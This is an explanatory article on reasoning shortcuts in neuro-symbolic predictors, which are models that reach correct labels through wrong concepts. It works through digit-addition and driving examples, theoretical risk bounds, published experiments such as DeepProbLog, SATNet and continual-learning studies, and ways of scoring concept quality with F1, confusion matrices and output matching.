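# Measuring concept quality separately from label accuracy in neuro-symbolic systems

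## What are concepts and labels, and how can a model get the labels right with the wrong concepts?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. One common kind of neuro-symbolic system is the neuro-symbolic predictor. Its neural part turns a raw input, such as a photograph, into a few properties that a person could name, and a fixed set of rules then infers an answer from those properties. Researchers call the properties concepts and the answer the label. In a driving system, the concepts might be "pedestrian present" and "red light present", and the label might be "stop" or "go".

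People usually judge a neuro-symbolic system by its label accuracy, the share of inputs for which the final answer is right. Label accuracy is a poor guide to concept quality because a predictor can get every label right while its concepts mean something other than what their names suggest. Researchers have therefore had to find ways to measure concept quality separately.

### From input to label

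*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), describes a prediction task in four parts: the input x, a vector of concepts c = (c₁, …, cₖ), the label y, and the prior knowledge K, which is the rules linking concepts to labels. The standard teaching example is digit addition. The input is a pair of images of handwritten digits, usually from the MNIST dataset. The two concepts are the digits in the images, the label is their sum, and the prior knowledge is the single rule y = c₁ + c₂.

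The neural part, called the concept extractor, outputs a probability for each concept. For a dashcam image, it might give 0.9 to "red light present" and 0.2 to "pedestrian present". Suppose the rule is that the car must stop exactly when at least one of the two is present. If the two concepts are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the label "stop" has probability 0.92.

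The general formula does the same bookkeeping for any set of rules:

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c; K)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The sum runs over all possible concept vectors. In each term, the first factor is the probability of the label given the concept vector, and the second is the extractor's probability for that vector. When the rules assign exactly one label to each concept vector, as in addition, the first factor is 1 for vectors that give the label y and 0 for the rest. The probability of the label 5 is therefore the total probability of six vectors: (0,5), (1,4), (2,3), (3,2), (4,1) and (5,0).

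Training normally uses labels alone, because having people annotate every concept in every image is expensive. The procedure adjusts the extractor to maximise the average log-probability of the correct labels in the training set D:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p(y \mid x; K)$$

This objective depends on the concepts only through the sum over c. If the images show a 2 and a 3, the objective reaches its optimum when the extractor puts all its probability on either (2,3) or (4,1).

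This is easy to overlook because the concepts have names. In an ordinary logic program, the symbol for "the first digit is 2" means what the programmer uses it to mean. Marconato and colleagues point out that people expect the same of trained predictors, where nothing enforces it. Training determines what each named output represents.

### Four frameworks

Most of the evidence on concept quality comes from four frameworks, which differ mainly in where the rules sit.

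*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduces a programming language of the same name (DPL) that treats a network's outputs as the probabilities of logical facts and computes the label probability exactly, using the sum above. The rules still apply after training, so a label that contradicts the concepts has probability zero.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the semantic loss (SL), a penalty added to the ordinary training loss. The penalty is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rules. To predict labels with SL, researchers have the network output both concepts and labels, and the rules apply only during training.

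*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes LTN, a method that replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and trains the network to satisfy the softened rules as fully as possible. At test time, the predictor takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that best fits the rules.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) also predicts concepts first, but it computes the label with a learned layer instead of fixed rules. Training it requires some concept annotations, so *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) defines concept accuracy and task accuracy separately.

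Switching between DPL, the semantic loss and LTN mostly does not solve this problem. When a concept extractor is certain of its concepts, right or wrong, DPL and LTN both return the label that ordinary logic would return. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that DPL's reasoning layer and the semantic loss have the same effect on the network underneath. Confident but wrong concepts that fit the labels in one of these frameworks therefore fit them in the others. In CBMs, the layer from concepts to labels can also go wrong, and Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to that case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

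### Two sums and three wrong readings

A very small version of digit addition shows the failure. Each training example pairs either an image of a 2 with an image of a 3, labelled 5, or an image of a 4 with an image of a 5, labelled 9. A single network reads each image separately, so its reading of one image cannot depend on the other. The table gives the intended reading and three wrong ones.

| | Intended | Mapping A | Mapping B | Mapping C |
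|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of 2 becomes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Image of 3 becomes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Image of 4 becomes | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Image of 5 becomes | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum for (2,3) | 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Sum for (4,5) | 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Label accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Mapping A swaps the digits within each pair. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a similar case with the digits 0 to 3, where swapping 1 and 2 still satisfies every constraint. Mapping B, which comes from the survey, looks more arbitrary and also gets every digit wrong. Mapping C reads 4 and 5 correctly, so it gets the second sum for the right reason, but it gives images of 3 and 4 the same value, which is a small instance of concept collapse. These are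 three of the 59 wrong mappings that fit both sums.

Why would training end up at one of them? Take the first pair and suppose that, early on, the network is torn between the intended reading and mapping B. It reads the image of a 2 as "2" with probability p and as "4" otherwise, and the image of a 3 as "3" with probability q and as "1" otherwise. The sum 5 comes out if both readings are intended or both are wrong, so its probability is

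$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

This equals 1 when p = q = 1 and also when p = q = 0. Its slope in p is 2q − 1, and its slope in q is 2p − 1. If both probabilities start below one half, both slopes are negative, so each small training step pushes p and q further down. The loss falls smoothly as the network approaches the wrong solution, p = q = 0. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that standard gradient-based training has no mechanism for leaving this solution once the network reaches it, because no available step improves the objective.

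This has happened in experiments. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues restricted digit addition to a few sums that wrong digits could also produce, and DeepProbLog learned the wrong digits.

More varied data would help here. Adding one pair of 2s with the label 4 would rule out all three wrong mappings, since A gives 6, B gives 8 and C gives 2. The new example forces the image of a 2 to mean 2, and the old one then forces the image of a 3 to mean 3. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024), when the training set covers every sum from 0 to 18, the only wrong mappings left are those that depend on the order of addition, and processing the two images separately removes these too. However, more data does not solve the problem in every task.

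### Pedestrians and red lights

The best-known counterexample is the driving task, whose rule, simplified, is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights outputs "red light present" when there is a pedestrian, and correctly infers "stop". It also correctly infers "stop" when there is a red light and "go" when there is neither.

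No amount of training data of this kind will reveal the error. Even if the training set contained every combination of pedestrians and red lights, the faulty model would give the same labels as the correct one, because the two concepts are interchangeable in the rule. The ambiguity here comes from the rule, whereas in the two-sum example it came from limited data. The concepts can therefore be wrong even when the labels are free of noise and the traffic rule is perfectly accurate.

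### The formal definition

Researchers call this kind of failure a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave a definition that papers from 2026 still use. Let G stand for the true concepts behind an input, p*(G | X) for their true distribution given the input, and θ for the parameters of the concept extractor. A reasoning shortcut is a concept distribution p_θ(C | X) that meets two conditions:

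$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta, D, K) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}, D, K) \quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \not\equiv p^*(G \mid X)$$

The two conditions are that the model fits the training labels as well as any setting of its parameters could, and that its concepts are not the true ones.

The first condition limits the definition to concept errors that remain when the training objective is already at its maximum, so the objective provides no further signal for correcting them. A half-trained network also has bad concepts, but its likelihood is poor too, and better training or more examples can in principle repair both. Real training runs only approach the maximum, so authors describing actual models tend to refer more loosely to near-perfect label accuracy, as *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) does.

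It often helps to ignore the probabilities and consider only which concept values the model predicts for each combination of true values. This function from true values to predicted ones is called the concept mapping, usually written α. The intended mapping is the identity, which leaves every value unchanged. A mapping is a shortcut if it differs from the identity but the rules still assign the same label to α(g) as to g for every true combination g in the training data. The set of combinations that occur in training is called the support. In the small addition task, the support contains only (2,3) and (4,5), which is why so many mappings give the correct labels.

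The definition is binary. Mappings A and C both count as reasoning shortcuts, although one gets every digit wrong and the other gets half of them right. Similarly, a driving model that confuses two of twenty concepts is classified the same way as one that confuses all twenty. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of degree, which label accuracy can't provide because it is 100% in all of them.

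### What goes wrong when the concepts are wrong

Marconato and colleagues say in the survey that reasoning shortcuts are harmless if the only goal is accurate labels that obey the rules, on data like the training data. But people choose neuro-symbolic predictors over ordinary neural networks largely for what the concepts are supposed to add.

One such benefit is explanation, since a user can ask which concepts led to a decision. If there is a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the faulty driving model will stop, but the trace of its reasoning will list a red light that isn't there.

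Another is reuse. Manhaeve and colleagues presented it as an advantage of DeepProbLog that a digit network learned from sums could then be used in arbitrary tasks involving digits. A network with mapping B fails when the task is to multiply a 2 and a 3, because it computes 4 × 1 = 4. Mapping A still gives the right products on the original pairs, since 3 × 2 is also 6, and it fails only when the task is subtraction or the pairs change. Bad concepts can therefore go unnoticed in a new task if the same concept errors leave its answers correct too.

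Reusing the learned concepts can do more harm in the driving case. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues imagine moving them into an autonomous ambulance with an extra rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance comes upon a pedestrian, its concept extractor outputs "red light present", and the new rule lets it drive on. The extra rule is reasonable and the ambulance follows it correctly.

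Formal verification is vulnerable to the same problem. To state and prove that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians, engineers need a definition of "pedestrian" that a computer can apply to images. In neuro-symbolic verification, a trained concept extractor provides this definition. If the extractor's "pedestrian" output responds to something else, the proof can be valid without showing that the vehicle stops for pedestrians.

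## Why did label accuracy hide wrong concepts?

For years, researchers mostly put wrong concepts down to accidents of training. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, reported a consensus that the rules ensure the network learns good concepts and that any faults are "learning artifacts". This was natural to believe because good labels on the standard benchmark do require good concepts. On other tasks, researchers tested their models on the same concept combinations as in training, tuned them by label score and assumed that each concept matched its name.

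### Digit addition, where good labels need good concepts

The standard benchmark is full MNIST addition, where the training set contains all pairs of digits and a single network reads both images. Marconato and colleagues used a version with sums from 0 to 17 in their 2023 paper on continual learning. After training on all the data at once with no digit labels, DeepProbLog got about 96% of the sums and 99% of the digits right. A sum usually comes out right only if both digits are right, so label accuracy was the stricter measure, and anyone who had seen it had little reason to check the digits as well.

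High label accuracy requires correct digit concepts here because the training set includes doubles such as 4 + 4. A network that consistently misreads a digit will get that digit's double wrong.

This only works if the network reads each image separately. A network that looks at both images together can get every sum right while misreading most of the digits. For sums up to 9, it can output 0 and the sum itself, and for larger sums it can output 9 and the sum minus 9. Shown a 3 and a 4, it outputs 0 and 7. If all pairs of digits are equally common, its label accuracy is 100% and its digit accuracy is 19%.

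The mix of training examples also affects digit accuracy. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, made six versions of MNIST addition by mixing easy and hard sums in different proportions, each with 30,000 training examples. From the easiest version to the hardest, average digit accuracy fell from 34% to 9% for the semantic loss and from 39% to 7% for LTN. Some of this drop may be ordinary training failure, which digit accuracy alone cannot distinguish from a reasoning shortcut. Still, a good result on one version was weak evidence about the next, even though the rule was addition in all of them.

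### Label risk and concept risk

Yang and colleagues also proposed a number for the gap between label quality and concept quality. In the notation that Marconato and colleagues use in their survey, it is the difference between two average losses:

$$\mathcal{R}_Y(f) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_f(y \mid x; K)] \qquad \mathcal{R}_C(f) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_f(g \mid x)]$$

Here f is the concept extractor, y is the correct label and g is the true concept vector. The label risk, R_Y, is zero when the model is always certain of the correct label. The concept risk, R_C, is zero when it is always certain of the true concepts. The difference R_C − R_Y is the shortcut risk. If the rules give each concept vector exactly one label, this difference can't be negative, because the probability of the correct label is a sum that already includes the probability of the true concepts. (The original definition subtracts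 the label loss on the training set, which is what training actually minimises.)

A model shown images of a 2 and a 3 might give probability 0.01 to the true pair (2,3) and 0.99 to (4,1). Both pairs add up to 5, so the label has probability 1 and the label risk is 0. The concept risk is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If the model gives the true pair a probability of one in a million and the rest to (4,1), the concept risk rises to 13.8 and the label risk is still 0.

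Yang and colleagues proved that a concept extractor can have zero label risk while its concept risk approaches infinity. The result holds when the extractor can be any function of the whole input and the complexity of the knowledge base is below C − 1, where C is the total number of concept vectors. Complexity here means the number of concept vectors that the rules exclude for each label, averaged over the data. It reaches its maximum of C − 1 when every label leaves exactly one vector.

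Most interesting tasks fall below that threshold. A driving task with three yes-or-no concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) has eight possible concept vectors. The label "go" is compatible with only one of them, so it excludes seven, while "stop" excludes only that one. If the data contain any stops, the average number of excluded vectors is below seven.

Full MNIST addition also falls short of the theorem's threshold. There are 100 pairs of digits, and if all are equally common, the sum excludes 93.3 of them on average, but the threshold is 99. A network could therefore fit the benchmark perfectly with bad concepts, as the network that processes both images together does. The good results on this benchmark depend on how people usually build the digit reader, since the addition rule alone would not be enough to produce them.

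The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict what a model will learn in training. A model can also have infinite concept risk even if it is wrong on only one kind of input, because the logarithm becomes infinite when the model gives the truth zero probability there.

Yang and colleagues had to restrict the extractor to get a finite bound. They either limited how confident it may be or assumed that pretraining had already made every wrong concept vector improbable. Both bounds get tighter as the rules exclude more. But the pretraining assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a network that gives every wrong vector a very small probability must give the right one a large probability.

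### When low label risk does limit concept risk

Wang and colleagues proved a more encouraging result in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023). It covers tasks where the input is k items drawn independently from the same source, and the same network reads each item separately. The rule must also be k-unambiguous, the survey's term for a rule that always gives different labels to k copies of one concept value and k copies of another. Addition of two digits meets this condition because c + c and d + d differ whenever c and d differ.

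Risk now means the share of wrong answers. Write e(c,d) for the probability that a random image shows the digit c and the network reads it as d. The probability that this happens with both images is e(c,d)². When it does, the true sum is 2c and the predicted sum is 2d, so the label is wrong. Adding up all the possible misreadings shows that the label risk is at least the sum of the squares e(c,d)². The concept risk is the sum of the e(c,d) themselves. There are 90 ways to misread one of ten digits as another, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

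$$\mathcal{R}_C \le \sqrt{90\,\mathcal{R}_Y}$$

For k items, the general bound on concept errors grows with the k-th root of the label risk, so concept errors must approach zero as label errors do.

This guarantee is weak at ordinary label accuracies. A label error of 1% still allows a concept error of up to 95%, and even a label error of 0.01% allows one of up to 9.5%. DeepProbLog's 99% digit accuracy was far better than the bound required. The theorem explains why perfect labels on this benchmark imply perfect digits, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of concept quality from a typical label score.

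If the rule fails the condition, high label accuracy may give no protection against wrong concepts. For example, the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 gets every label right but every concept wrong, so its label risk is 0 and its concept risk is 1.

The two theorems are compatible because they allow different networks. Yang and colleagues let the extractor use the whole input in any way, while Wang and colleagues limit it to processing one item at a time. The encouraging result doesn't cover the driving task, because "pedestrian" and "red light" are different concepts in the same scene rather than two examples of one concept. Success on digits therefore gave no reason to expect success on driving.

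He and Li (2025) give a more general criterion in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*. They translate a task into a constraint problem, whose solutions are the concept assignments that fit the labels, and prove that the task is learnable if and only if there is exactly one solution. If there are several, the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree.

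### Test sets with the same combinations

Machine learning researchers normally hold back some data for testing because training scores can be misleading. This works well against memorisation, because a network that has memorised its training images will do badly on new ones. But a reasoning shortcut also works on new images. If a network has learned to read 2 as 4 and 3 as 1, it will misread new handwritten digits in the same way and still give the correct sum, 5, for a 2 and a 3.

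An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set and has the same support, so a shortcut that gets the training labels right also gets the test labels right. A larger test set only makes the estimate of label accuracy more precise.

In some tasks, label accuracy can hide wrong concepts even when the training data cover every possible input. Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained DeepProbLog to predict the XOR of three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. They gave the network the bits themselves instead of images, so it had nothing difficult to recognise, and trained it on all eight combinations without noise. The model still found solutions that fit the labels optimally but got the bits wrong. A test of label accuracy would miss this error, because it could only use the same eight inputs, all of which the model labelled correctly.

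### Choosing models by label score

Researchers usually train several versions of a model with different learning rates, penalties and stopping points, then keep the one that does best on a validation set. If they score the versions by label accuracy, they may throw away the one with the best concepts.

This could easily happen on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images annotated with driving actions and the concepts behind them. Yang and colleagues used it to compare DPL with abductive learning. In abductive learning, the network predicts the concepts, a reasoning step searches for the closest concept vector that fits the correct label, and the network then trains on that vector as if it were correct. They tried four versions, each with a different definition of "closest". One picks any fitting vector at random, another prefers the vector that changes the fewest of the network's predictions,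 and the other two prefer vectors that get a high probability from either the network itself or a separate pretrained model.

| Training method | Label accuracy (%) | Concept accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive, fewest changes | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Abductive, network's own probabilities | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| Abductive, random fitting vector | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Abductive, pretrained model's probabilities | 74.0 | 85.1 |
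| DPL | 69.0 | 57.7 |

The version with the pretrained model scores best on concepts but ranks fourth out of five on labels, so anyone choosing by labels would pass over it. The fewest-changes version scores 1.3 points higher than it on labels but 8.2 points lower on concepts. Label scores are still of some use here, since DPL is well behind on both measures.

Better concepts shouldn't lower label accuracy if the rules are perfect and the network reads every concept correctly. A likely explanation for the drop is that real networks make mistakes, and a network without a pretrained model to constrain its concepts can more freely shift them in whatever direction improves label accuracy.

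Even researchers studying concept quality chose their settings by label accuracy. In the 2023 continual-learning paper, Marconato and colleagues used label accuracy on validation data to pick the learning rates and the weight given to concept annotations in training. This is understandable, because scoring concepts takes annotations that most datasets don't have. But once several models predict labels almost perfectly, the small remaining differences in label accuracy are a poor guide to which model has the right concepts.

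### Taking the names at face value

Someone writing a program for digit addition would probably define ten outputs for the left digit and ten for the right. Marconato and colleagues point out in the survey that a trained network may well use the first ten for the right digit and the other ten for the left, which gives the same sum. A programmer who checks the code will find sensible names and a correct rule, because the mistake is in the trained weights.

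Researchers ran into reasoning shortcuts years before anyone had a theory of them. The survey lists the 2018 paper that introduced DeepProbLog among the works where they appeared. SATNet, a 2019 neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples, was a more public example of the problem.

SATNet's best-known result was on visual Sudoku, where it had to complete partly filled boards of handwritten digits without being programmed with the rules. Its developers reported that it completed 63.2% of boards without a mistake, while conventional networks completed none. The system appeared to have learned the digits and the rules together.

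In 2020, Oscar Chang and colleagues found that the training labels included the digits already on the board, so the digit reader had been getting the answers directly. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) repeated the comparison. With the leaked digits, SATNet solved 66.5% of boards and read 99.0% of the given digits correctly. Without them, it solved none and read 11.6% of the digits correctly, about the same as random guessing among nine digits.

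The original label score didn't show where the network's knowledge of digits came from. People thought the network had learned to read digits by solving the puzzle, but it had received ordinary supervised training. This case isn't quite a reasoning shortcut, because the label score collapsed along with the concepts once the leak was removed.

Topan and colleagues got the system working again without the leak. They sorted the digit images into nine groups by appearance, then let the system work out which group was which digit while it learned the puzzle. This raised the share of solved boards to 64.8% and digit accuracy to 98.9%. The method worked only if the initial grouping was at least about 88% accurate, and 4 out of 10 grouping runs weren't accurate enough. The researchers still used label accuracy to decide when to stop matching groups to digits.

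### The experiments that named the problem

The term "reasoning shortcut" comes from the 2023 paper on continual learning, where a model must learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Bad concepts are especially harmful in this setting because a shortcut that fits one task can damage the concepts the model needs for another. Marconato and colleagues built three task series, one without shortcuts and two with them.

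The series without shortcuts was digit addition in nine stages, with two new sums at each stage. The experiment paired DeepProbLog with four methods that store some old examples and replay them during later stages. None of the models had concept annotations.

| Replay method | Label accuracy (%) | Concept accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 44.3 | 62.0 |
| DER++ | 62.2 | 77.1 |
| DER | 68.3 | 81.3 |
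| COOL | 71.9 | 84.5 |

Both columns rank the methods in the same order, so choosing by label accuracy works on a task like this. ER replays old examples with their labels, and DER and DER++ also use the old model's outputs. COOL, the method the paper proposes, stores the old model's concept predictions and penalises the new model when its concept predictions drift from them. It can also train on a few examples with concept annotations.

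One of the series with shortcuts had two tasks. The first contained only even digits, in the sums 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, and the second contained all sums of odd digits. The four even sums give four equations with five unknowns, so they don't determine the digits until the model picks a value for 4. A handwritten 4 looks a lot like a 9, and models often read it as one. The model can then still get all four sums right by reading 0 as 5, 6 as 1, 2 as 7 and 8 as 3. The second task doesn't correct this, since it contains no even digits.

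The other series, CLE4EVR, used computer-generated images of two objects. The model had to decide whether they had the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks used two of the ten colours and two of the ten shapes, and none appeared in more than one task. A model can therefore call red and grey "colour 1" and "colour 2" in the first task and reuse the same two names for green and blue in the second. It never has to compare red with green, so it can label every image correctly while confusing the two.

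The table compares DER++ with COOL after the last task. Both methods had concept annotations for the same share of training examples, about 12 images per task for CLE4EVR.

| Task series and share annotated | Method | Label accuracy (%) | Concept accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even then odd digits, 10% | DER++ | 82.1 | 49.4 |
| Even then odd digits, 10% | COOL | 70.7 | 80.2 |
| CLE4EVR, 1% | DER++ | 83.0 | 20.9 |
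| CLE4EVR, 1% | COOL | 83.2 | 85.9 |

On the digits, DER++ is 11 points better than COOL on label accuracy but 31 points worse on concept accuracy. A model that reads the odd digits correctly and mistakes every even digit for an odd one would have a concept accuracy of about 50%. On CLE4EVR, two models whose concept accuracies are 65 points apart have practically the same label accuracy. On new combinations of familiar objects, COOL got 91.1% of labels right, compared with 32.4% for DER++.

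Concept annotations alone weren't enough. DER++ had them too, but it learned good concepts for one task and lost them in the next, where a shortcut predicted the labels just as well. COOL also needed the annotations. Without any, its concept accuracy on CLE4EVR was 8.5%, because it had no good concepts to preserve. In the same setting, DER++ had the highest label accuracy of any method, 85.5%, but its concept accuracy was 11.1%.

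## How are learned concepts scored against annotations?

To score a predictor's concepts, researchers need a test set in which people have recorded the true concept values. The same predictions can still get very different scores depending on how researchers average over concepts and whose annotations they use.

### Accuracy, F1 and exact match

Concept accuracy is the share of individual concept predictions that agree with the annotations. If a model makes 21 yes-or-no predictions for each of 100 images, there are 2,100 predictions to check.

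Exact match is stricter, because an image counts as correct only if every concept in it is correct. Suppose a model gets each of 21 concepts right in 95% of images. If its errors are independent, exact match is 0.95²¹, or about 34%. If the errors all fall in the same images, it is 95%, and if every image contains at least one error, it is 0%. The rules take the whole concept vector as input, so exact match is closer to measuring the quality of that input.

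Neither measure is much good for rare concepts. Take 1,000 dashcam images and a model that never detects pedestrians:

| Concept | Images with it | Correctly detected | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 400 | 380 | 20 | 96% | 0.95 |
| Green light | 400 | 380 | 20 | 96% | 0.95 |
| Pedestrian | 20 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Average | | | | 96.7% | 0.63 |

The useless pedestrian detector has the highest accuracy of the three because it is correct on the 980 images without a pedestrian. Exact match doesn't reveal the problem either, since the three concepts have only 100 errors between them, which keeps it at 90% or higher.

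The last column shows the F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly reporting that something is absent:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of images in which the model correctly detects the concept, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A model that never predicts the concept has no correct detections, so its F1 is 0 however rare the concept is.

For driving datasets with 21 yes-or-no concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark suite computes F1 for each concept and takes the mean. For concepts with several values, such as digits, it uses macro F1, which computes F1 for each value and averages the scores with equal weight.

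These two conventions give different results for a yes-or-no concept. Macro F1 also averages in the F1 for "no pedestrian", which is 0.99, so the pedestrian detector would score about 0.49 instead of 0. A paper that reports "concept F1" therefore needs to specify which version it uses.

### Reading a confusion matrix

A concept confusion matrix shows which mistakes a model makes. Each row is a true value, each column is a predicted value, and correct predictions lie on the diagonal. Here is the matrix for mapping A from the two-sum example, which swaps 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, on a test set with 100 images of each digit:

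| True digit | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Read as 3 | Read as 4 | Read as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

And here is mapping C, which gets 4 and 5 right:

| True digit | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Read as 3 | Read as 4 | Read as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
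| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under mapping A, no two rows share a column, so the network distinguishes all four digits but gives them the wrong names. Concept collapse measures the merging that occurs under mapping C, where the rows for 3 and 4 share a column and the output "4" is not enough to identify the digit in the image.

The F1 scores for mapping C are 0 for the digits 2 and 3, 0.67 for 4 and 1 for 5. The score for 4 is below 1 because half of the images the network classifies as 4 are really 3s, even though it classifies every actual 4 correctly. The average is 0.42, or 0.33 if the software also includes the digit 1, which the network predicts but which never occurs in the test set.

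If a row has entries in several columns, the model classifies that value inconsistently. This can happen because the model is poorly trained or because its classification of one concept depends on what else is in the input.

A confusion matrix can also have a row for each complete concept vector, so that its diagonal contains the exact matches. A matrix for all 21 driving concepts in BDD-OIA would have more than two million rows, so Marconato and colleagues drew a separate matrix for each driving action. For some actions, DPL trained without concept annotations predicted the same concept vector whatever was in the image.

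### One failed digit behind a 76% average

MNIST-AddMul, a small task by Marconato and colleagues, shows why it's worth looking at each concept separately. The training images contain only three pairs of digits: (0,1), (0,2) and (1,3). A model learns to predict either the sum of each pair, the product, or both. These are the results for SL, averaged over ten runs:

| Label used in training | Label F1 (%) | Concept F1 (%) |
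|---|---|---|
| Sum | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Product | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Both | 100.0 | 99.8 |

When SL trains on products, its concept F1 is 76%, but its errors are not spread evenly across the digits, and it never reads a 2 correctly. The 2 occurs only beside a 0, so the product is 0 whatever digit the network predicts for the 2, and training does not correct the error. The pair (1,3) does constrain the other digits, though it would also allow the network to swap 1 and 3.

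Only one wrong solution fits the sum labels, and SL learned it. If the network reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, it gets the sums 1, 2 and 4 right but every digit wrong. This mapping does not fit the product labels, which is why training on both sums and products works so well.

If one of four digits has an F1 of 0, a plain average can't exceed 75%. But LTN, which also never classifies the 2 correctly, scored 78.1% on the product task with almost no variation between runs. The published figures are described as macro averages, but they probably weight the digits in some other way, perhaps by how often each one occurs. Reporting a score for each digit would have avoided this ambiguity.

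### Is 95% a useful threshold?

Marconato and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that a concept F1 below 95% typically indicates a reasoning shortcut. They based it on a version of digit addition in which each training pair contained only even digits or only odd digits.

The score works quite well for handwritten digits. They are easy to recognise, so a large shortfall usually means that the network has systematically misread at least one of them. With several extra training penalties, DPL reached 96.2% and LTN 98.5%, and their confusion matrices showed that they had identified the digits correctly. A version of DPL with fewer penalties averaged 88.0%. One of its runs failed on the digit 7, while others recovered every digit.

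The rule-of-thumb threshold doesn't carry over to BDD-OIA. The researchers trained one concept extractor there on full concept annotations and then froze it, so the driving labels had no influence on its concepts. It still reached a concept F1 of only 60.3%, which the threshold would wrongly flag as a shortcut. The extractor's errors must have come from hard images, poor annotations or ordinary limits of training.

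A better approach is to compare a model with the same kind of extractor trained on full annotations. On BDD-OIA, DPL without concept annotations had a concept F1 of 39.4%, about 21 points below that reference, but a higher label F1 (71.4% against 64.8%). Together, these results are much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a concept F1 below 95% alone.

A model can also pass the threshold with a real shortcut. Suppose a driving model classifies all 20 pedestrians in a test set as red lights, correctly detects all 400 real red lights, and makes no other mistakes. Its F1 is 0 for pedestrians, 0.976 for red lights and 1 for the other 19 concepts, so the average is 95.1%. One complete failure lowers the average by at least ten points with ten digits, but can lower it by less than five with 21 concepts.

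### Matching outputs to names

These scores all depend on knowing which output stands for which concept. Researchers know this when the rules are fixed. In digit addition, the rule uses the output "3" as the number 3, so that output has to mean 3.

Some models learn the rules along with the concepts, without any concept annotations, so their outputs start without names. Such a model might use output 7 for images of a 3, which is harmless as long as the learned label layer also treats output 7 as a 3. If the ten outputs of a perfect digit reader were named at random, its digit accuracy would average only 10%, because on average one name in ten would be right.

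To score such models fairly, Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) first match the outputs to the annotated concepts. They measure how strongly each output correlates with each concept and choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. Ten digits have 3,628,800 possible matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. The researchers then compute F1 using the matched names.

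On full MNIST addition, a CBM without concept annotations got a concept F1 of 99% after this matching. Models that had really confused the digits still scored low after matching. When the label was only whether the sum was odd or even, the same kind of model scored 9%.

For a model with fixed rules, however, matching can remove exactly the error that researchers are looking for. In the two-sum example, it has this effect:

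| Mapping | Digit accuracy with the original names | Digit accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 50% | 75% |

Mapping A only swaps names, so its score is perfect after matching. Mapping C goes from best to worst in the ranking because renaming can't separate two digits that the network has merged. A matched score therefore measures how well the network distinguishes the digits. Researchers need the unmatched score to check whether the network's outputs have the meanings used in the rule.

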